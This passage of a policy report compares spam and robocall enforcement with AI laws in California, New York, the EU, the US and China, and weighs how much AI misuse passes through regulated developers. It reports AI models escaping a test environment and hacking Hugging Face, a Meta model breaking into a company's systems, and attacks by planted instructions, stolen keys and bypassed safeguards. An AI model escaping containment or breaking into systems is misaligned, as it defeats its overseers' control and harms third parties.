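A gateway that refuses can lose its business, because the FCC can order every other American network to stop accepting its calls. The FCC used this power on 13 November 2026 against eight providers that had ignored tracebacks, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). It gave the other networks two days to comply.

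The clearest results come from the Federal Trade Commission, which wrote to 24 gateways that had let in calls from about 307 illegal campaigns. These gateways had 1,043 tracebacks before the letters and 196 afterwards. Commsrisk, a trade site on telecoms fraud, notes that two uncooperative providers accounted for 147 of the 196, leaving 49 for the other 22. The Federal Trade Commission later gave the reduced figure as 306, perhaps because some traffic had come back or because the agency had counted over a longer period.

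Tracebacks also cover only a sample of calls. One may represent a campaign of millions of calls, and the number of tracebacks depends on how many calls investigators choose to trace. Early in 2024, the FCC and FTC announced that letters to seven more gateways had worked. They cited a falling number of tracebacks but gave no detailed data on calls, as Warminsky pointed out in *Feds say anti-robocall efforts appear to be working against foreign sources*. The FCC did report that robocalls about car warranties fell 99% after one of its actions and that those about student loans fell 88% in a month. These are large effects on particular scams, but callers can change their script.

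Callers can also switch gateways. The seven gateways in the second round had been involved in 452 tracebacks. By the FTC's later count, tracebacks involving the first 24 had fallen by 737, so the leakage rate would have been about 61% if all 452 came from callers who had moved. It was probably lower, since the seven may have been carrying such calls all along, but the agencies did not publish the dates needed to check. Some gateways may also have come back under new names. Telecompetitor, a telecoms news site, describes the FCC's case against One Owl Telecom, the successor to One Eye, which had already been in trouble with the agency.

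Americans still received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), though the total includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. The FCC wrote in 2026 that overseas call centres "flood America" with illegal calls. That April it proposed a $4.5 million fine for Voxbeam, a gateway that had allegedly accepted calls impersonating American banks from a foreign company not on the FCC's register, the law firm Roth Jackson reports. In November it voted to deny several Chinese telecoms firms direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*.

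Commsrisk objects that criminals go unpunished while honest phone companies face more and more duties. Criminal callers abroad do largely go unpunished. But gateway providers are paid to carry the illegal calls, and most of those the FTC contacted found that they could reduce them. Whether the cost to other phone companies is justified depends on how many calls the rules stop, and there is too little published evidence to tell.

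### Where the law came in

Email providers needed little help from the law. Congress had left them free to refuse any mail, and no statute told them to block port 25 or demand authentication. Google's rules for bulk senders resemble anti-spam law in requiring honest identification and a way to unsubscribe, but Google can block a sender in Russia who ignores its rules without anyone having to find him. Anti-spam law may have made Google's rules easier to introduce because big companies already had to offer an unsubscribe link, though nobody seems to have measured this.

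The networks that cut off McColo acted on a newspaper's evidence, without a court order. To take down the Rustock botnet, Microsoft did go to court. It sued the botnet's unnamed operators, who were out of reach, and US marshals helped it seize control servers from hosting companies in the United States. The suit would have achieved much less if the servers had been in Russia.

The payment campaign depended on trademark law and on card networks' contracts with banks. The White House official responsible for intellectual property helped set it up by taking part in the 2010 talks that led card companies to accept complaints from brand owners. But the campaign offered no way to act against spam for products that copied no brand, such as herbal remedies, which Levchenko and colleagues note were largely unregulated.

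Only the robocall measures resembled CAN-SPAM in using a law to put duties on businesses. But they put those duties on companies that the law could reach and that criminals needed, whereas CAN-SPAM put them on the senders. A scammer in another country can ignore the FCC, but he has to find an American company willing to risk its connection to the phone network for him.

### How much email is spam now

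Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company. That was 2.28 percentage points lower than in 2024, but the share rose late in the year and reached 52.87% in November. It is still far below the 60–80% that filtering companies usually reported in the mid-2000s. A 45% share means about 80 spam messages for every 100 others, compared with 400 at an 80% share. The figures come from different companies, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but there is little doubt that spam's share fell. Most of the fall had happened by 2021, when the share was 45.1% according to the figures the Canadian government uses.

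Russia was the largest source in 2025, with 32.5% of spam, followed by China with 19.1% and the United States with 10.57%. Like the older rankings, these may not show where the spammers are, since a spammer can use machines in another country.

Filters keep most of this spam out of inboxes, but the more worrying messages are those that do harm when they get through. Kaspersky's products blocked 144.7 million malicious email attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before, even though spam's share of email fell. Some of the increase could come from better detection or changes in Kaspersky's customer base.

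## Which AI developers do current rules bind, and which do they leave out?

CAN-SPAM applied to anyone who sent commercial email, including Levashov, and the authorities then had to work out whom they could catch. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union put their heaviest duties on companies that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, so these laws do not cover most people who build, alter or misuse AI. The US federal government has asked a still smaller group to voluntarily submit models for testing, and it left out companies that publish their models' weights.

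### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number. Any further training the developer does on an earlier model counts towards the total.

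Every developer above that line must publish a short report on each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.

If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must do much more. It must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to them and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

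Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under the act. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A developer probably has more to fear from a public lawsuit accusing it of breaking its own safety promises than from the penalty itself.

The legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. SB 53's direct benefit may therefore be small for now. The law matters more if a developer later wants to drop a safeguard quietly, because the developer would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

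SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as selling access. Meta and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, so whether the act covers one of their models depends on how much computing went into it. A company that trained an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the act, however good the model was at hacking.

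The legislature chose this to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The act is also limited to very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A gang's use of a model to defraud pensioners one at a time falls far below these thresholds.

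SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model must be reported only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026, carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Under this definition, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach, unless the models had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

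One clause addresses the problem of unbound competitors. A developer can disregard the risk from information that people could already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. OpenAI therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a Chinese open-weight model would give it too. Without that limit, each new open-weight release could have reduced what the covered firms had to guard against.

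Outsiders have little information so far for judging enforcement. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026.

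The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the same two tiers of duties, with the heavier duties on large frontier developers.

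The two states therefore bind nearly the same companies, but New York adds a second enforcer. The act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

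The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. On paper, a large Chinese developer whose model runs on a server in Manhattan could have to file the same reports as OpenAI.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2003 Congress displaced a stricter California spam law by passing CAN-SPAM. Congress has not yet passed a similar act for AI, and the White House has tried to limit state AI laws by other means. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but it can't repeal a state law by itself.

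The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law. That law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill, released in June 2026, that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws.

The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology training company, the bill would suspend conflicting state laws for three years and has stalled in the House over that provision. The current Congress ends in early January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce the bill.

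A federal act with similar duties might not reduce the number of companies bound, since nearly all the large American developers already fall under SB 53. It would matter if it set a lower threshold or weaker duties, as critics said CAN-SPAM did. If federal and state rules overlap, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept reports made under the federal rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict.

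### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more broadly. It puts duties on anyone who offers a "general-purpose" model in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of California's threshold, and can generate text, speech, images or video.

Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and the Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in that category. Providers of models in this category must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents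 and protect the model from theft.

Open-source developers don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other businesses if they publish the model's weights and information about its design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Foreign developers who meet this condition also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU. The copyright and training-data duties still apply.

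A developer loses the relief if its model is classed as carrying systemic risk, and it can also lose it because of its licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that are free only for research, models that require large users to get a separate licence, and models that the developer charges for. Many models called open source are only open-weight, and some of their licences would fail this test.

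The EU and California therefore treat some of the same models differently. A developer has no duties under SB 53 for an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but in the EU it has the full set of duties for that model, including testing and incident reports.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, though withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect copies that people already have.

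### Washington's voluntary tests

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

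Trump administration officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

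*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that the framework applies to closed American models that show leading skills in cybersecurity and hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not.

It is doubtful that the scheme is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials agreed. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Ramkumar also reports that industry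 executives thought skipping the review was risky.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on a statute, just as Telstra would respond to a regulator's informal warning. These reasons are weaker for developers abroad. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that".

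The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a month before the framework, warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models too narrowly. Officials have since left such a gap, at least for open-weight models, by deliberately excluding them from the definition.

### Why Washington exempted open-weight models

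The administration has said little about its reasons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a Las Vegas conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role", according to *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case to lawmakers, saying that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

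Lobbying seems to have mattered too. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework, but the timing doesn't prove he asked for the exemption.

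People who defend leaving open models out of safety reviews often argue that testing them is pointless because users can remove a published model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes, so the government would be testing a version that criminals won't use. They also doubt that the government could do anything about a model that failed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked what the alternative was, since restricting American developers is unlikely to stop people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

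MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that the risks don't depend on whether a developer publishes the weights. One of Meta's closed models, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 could face less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can withdraw a closed model but can't take back published weights.

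He also argues that developers of open-weight models shouldn't omit safeguards just because people can remove them, since people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. That comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the developer of a closed model can still respond when someone gets around a safeguard, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't.

The executive order calls for a test of hacking ability, whereas the argument that testing is pointless applies to tests of safeguards. Officials could measure what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, as criminals would run it. The result would be useful even if the government had no power to block the release, because hospitals, banks and software makers could use the 30 days to fix the weaknesses the model had found. This warning matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because releasing open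 weights is permanent.

A test before release would do nothing about Chinese models whose developers don't take part. The US and Chinese governments might agree on testing, but MacCarthy thinks exempting open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models and that their use in the United States was being negotiated separately.

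The exemption may not help the companies it favors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some makers of American open-weight models fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others think the exemption will help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they face fewer obstacles. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese developers. The size of these effects is unknown, and they could partly cancel out.

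On the day officials presented the framework, they told companies that they might extend it to open models, Mitchell reports. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so. By 13 October the White House still had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

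The gap is large if measured by use. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among many models, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap alternatives, so these models' share is likely lower elsewhere.

### What China requires of its own developers

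China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States, but its rules mostly concern what people in China see. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers a text, image, audio or video generator to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content, which must not undermine state power or promote violence, among other things. Those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

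China's generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Alibaba must meet the requirements when it runs a chatbot for Chinese users, but the measures require little of it when it publishes model weights for a programmer in Ohio to download. The official standard for testing these services concentrates on political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into foreign computers.

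This may change as Chinese models catch up. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, thinks Beijing could decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). But open release has helped Chinese companies win users around the world, which gives the government a reason not to restrict it. If Beijing did restrict it, it could enforce the rule much more easily than California could, because the developers' staff and servers are mostly in China.

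American state and EU laws can formally bind a Chinese developer. SB 53's definitions are not limited to American companies, and the AI Act explicitly covers foreign providers. Alibaba has customers and contracts abroad that a regulator could threaten. A smaller company that only puts files on a website may have no office, money or employees within a regulator's reach, which would leave it in much the same position as Levashov in St. Petersburg.

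### People who modify models, and criminals who use them

Someone who downloads a model and retrains it can make it more dangerous, but hardly any rules for developers apply to them. SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Removing a model's safeguards might take 10^20 operations, a millionth of that amount. The EU guidelines hold someone who modifies a model responsible as a provider if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so a person who removed the safeguards would be exempt there too.

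Other changes involve no training. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code, open files and act by itself. A harness doesn't count towards a training threshold, and the person who writes one has no duties under SB 53.

The AI laws described here put few duties on criminal users, but ordinary criminal law still applies to them. In the United States, hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud are federal crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. The June order created no new offence, but it told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. As with CAN-SPAM's prison terms, the effect depends on whether the authorities can identify offenders and bring them to court.

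| Group | Bound on paper? | Enforceable in practice? | By which rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed US developers | Yes, above the computing thresholds. The heaviest state duties also require revenue over $500 million | Mostly. They have known addresses, money and a reputation to protect | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027; EU AI Act; for the most capable models, the voluntary federal framework |
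| US open-weight developers | Yes, above the same thresholds, but the federal framework exempted them in August 2026 | Yes before release. Afterwards regulators can punish the developer but not recall the model | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027; EU AI Act, with relief for open-source models below systemic risk |
| Foreign open-weight developers | Partly. It depends on the size of the model and where the developer offers it | Weakly, unless the developer has business in the regulator's territory. China can enforce its own rules at home | EU AI Act; possibly SB 53 and the RAISE Act; for Chinese developers, rules on services offered in China |
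| Those who modify a model | Rarely. Most use far too little computing power | Hardly at all, since few regulators would know who they are | EU AI Act if the retraining used more than a third of the original computing power; SB 53 and the RAISE Act if it passed 10^26 operations |
| Criminal users | Yes | Only if investigators can identify them and a court can reach them | Ordinary criminal laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud |

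## How much AI misuse happens outside the firms that are bound?

For spam, MX Logic's figure of at most 7% gave a rough idea of how much compliance by covered firms could achieve on its own. There is no comparable figure for AI, because developers see the misuse on their own services but hardly anyone sees the rest.

The relevant share is of the harm AI adds, because some crimes involving AI would have happened without it. For example, a burglar who asks a chatbot for directions would probably have found the house anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, calls the added harm "uplift" and tries to judge it by how much AI increased an attack's speed, breadth or depth.

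### Five routes to a model

The simplest way to misuse AI is through an account with a major closed service. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, had used for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. A covered firm can in principle see this kind of misuse, but a fraudster's request to translate a love letter looks much like anyone else's.

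Some people misuse AI models through someone else's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, also took AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

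All of this misuse ran through a covered firm, where it appeared under an honest customer's name. Because of stolen access, covered firms still account for a large share of the harm, but a rule can remove a smaller fraction of it. Checking customers' identities does little to stop someone with a stolen key, but refusing dangerous requests works no matter who is using the key.

The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. This is some of the best evidence that closed models matter to criminals, since few people would pay rising prices for a stolen account if a free model worked as well. It isn't conclusive, because some buyers may want cheap access for ordinary work, and a free model still needs expensive hardware to run.

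Criminals can also buy AI tools made for them. Sellers of one such service, Xanthorox, claimed that it ran on its own model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. In another case, described by Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details. Adverts and forum posts are therefore poor evidence of which models criminals use.

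Attackers sometimes take over an AI system that belongs to the victim. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools during the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. It is hard to say how much of the loss counts as AI misuse. Duties on the underlying model's developer would not have determined how much access Binance gave its tool.

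Criminals also target AI companies. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions that made an AI vendor's testing system reveal its keys, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's view that companies' rapid adoption of AI coding tools has significantly increased the risk of attacks through their software suppliers.

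Misuse is least documented when people run open-weight models privately. They can remove the safeguards on these models, and some models have few to begin with. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The test shows that the model would comply with such requests from criminals, but not how many criminals have made them.

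### What developers see

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have got better at catching the dangerous ones. The company also included only accounts it had enough detail about, which probably favored long, elaborate attacks over one-off requests.

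Anthropic's September report covers the cases the company considered most notable and novel, so it does not measure typical misuse. The company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but criminals may also have found the weaker models good enough, or misused the stronger ones without being detected.

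OpenAI also reports, in its case studies *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators use different AI models at different stages. Its 2025 report of the same title gives the example of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos.

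Google sees somewhat more, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations and on misuse of Gemini, Google's own model. The November issue also covers misuse of other companies' tools, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work by themselves. But investigators at a victim's company can often recover an attacker's software and seldom the conversation in which a model wrote it. Google also benefits if customers think the threat is growing, because it sells security products. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), Google's short summary of the report, promotes one of them.

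None of these reports can show what share of misuse passes through covered firms, because they include only the misuse that developers catch. Suppose criminals ran 1,000 scams with AI. If 900 of them (90%) used closed services and developers caught a third of those, they would report 300 cases. The number would be the same if only 300 scams (30%) had used closed services and developers had caught every one.

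Evidence from criminals would be more useful than evidence from AI services. Police who seize a suspect's computer can look for the models installed on it and the accounts it has used. If they recorded this for 300 randomly chosen cases of AI-assisted fraud, they could estimate the share of such cases that involved covered firms to within about six percentage points. The estimate would describe only criminals the police catch, who may be more likely than others to use an account in their own name.

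### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much misuse could run on private models depends partly on how good those models are. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of a four-to-seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI researchers gave both kinds of model the same hacking tests, found the closed model whose results an open-weight model matched, and counted the months between the two releases.

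One set of tests had 70 short tasks. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight typically need at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

In the other tests, a model had to attack simulated networks without help. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI ran most models ten times and averaged how far they got. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives the seven-month figure. AISI puts less weight on this result because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it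 lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long projects.

The range describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the short tasks. It trailed by more than seven months in the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not itself at the frontier.

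AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them, as a determined attacker might. Its test networks had no active defenders or security software, so the results are less informative about attacks on well-protected companies. The study covered only hacking, and it measured the lag from each closed model's public release, although a developer can use a model internally before then. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026.

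AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model from Anthropic. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

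Test scores can make the same gap look much larger. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether a model could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible with a gap of a few months, because closed models improved so quickly that spring that even a few months made a large difference in skill.

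Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On that index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is where closed models were six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, on models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
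| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, one pair of models | About 5 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, from outside data | General ability | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Epoch AI's two averages cover different periods, and a one-month difference between them is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Open-weight models appear to be further behind on hacking than in general, according to its estimates. Their developers may train them harder for popular general tests, which would make the general gap look smaller than the gap on many practical tasks.

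Because the delay is only a few months, a criminal who wants a capable private model can usually get one. Most criminals may not have bothered, though, especially if an ordinary account or a stolen key is easier to use.

### Which harms pass through covered firms

Covered firms probably still account for most of the AI use in serious break-ins, though I would put the odds only somewhat above even.

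The rising price of stolen accounts and the reliance of Xanthorox's makers on commercial models both point that way. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminal and state-backed attackers increasingly use AI to automate their work and do more of it.

But the evidence about Xanthorox dates from February 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and by June GLM-5.2 roughly matched the Opus models of the previous winter. None of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique. The share of break-ins that use covered firms' models may therefore have fallen since those cases, and no published count would show the decline.

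Covered firms probably account for a large share of AI use in covert influence campaigns, but AI seems to have added little harm. One French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another elaborate operation that apparently reached small audiences. Anthropic found the widest real reach where state broadcasters carried the material, which they could have done without AI. In another Russian campaign, much of what a front organisation published was research by local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

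Fraud is more mixed, with some of it happening outside the bound firms, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The Poipet scammers used ChatGPT, but writing a convincing message from a fake bank doesn't take a frontier model. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that cloned voices and live video deepfakes were making fraud more dangerous. A voice-cloning program can take far less computing power to train than California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so its developer may have no duties under the state's law. Victims can seldom tell the police which program made the voice they heard.

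Covered firms probably account for little of the AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material, studied one dark-web forum for a month in 2023 and found 20,254 AI-generated images. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where they could not be detected. Commercial image generators can also produce such images if their filters fail, but an offender who uses one risks being reported.

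The charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Part of the increase may come from analysts searching harder or recognising more AI videos, but that is unlikely to explain all of a rise of more than 260-fold. The figures count videos, not offenders or the software they used, so they can't be used to calculate the exact share of this misuse that involved covered firms' software.

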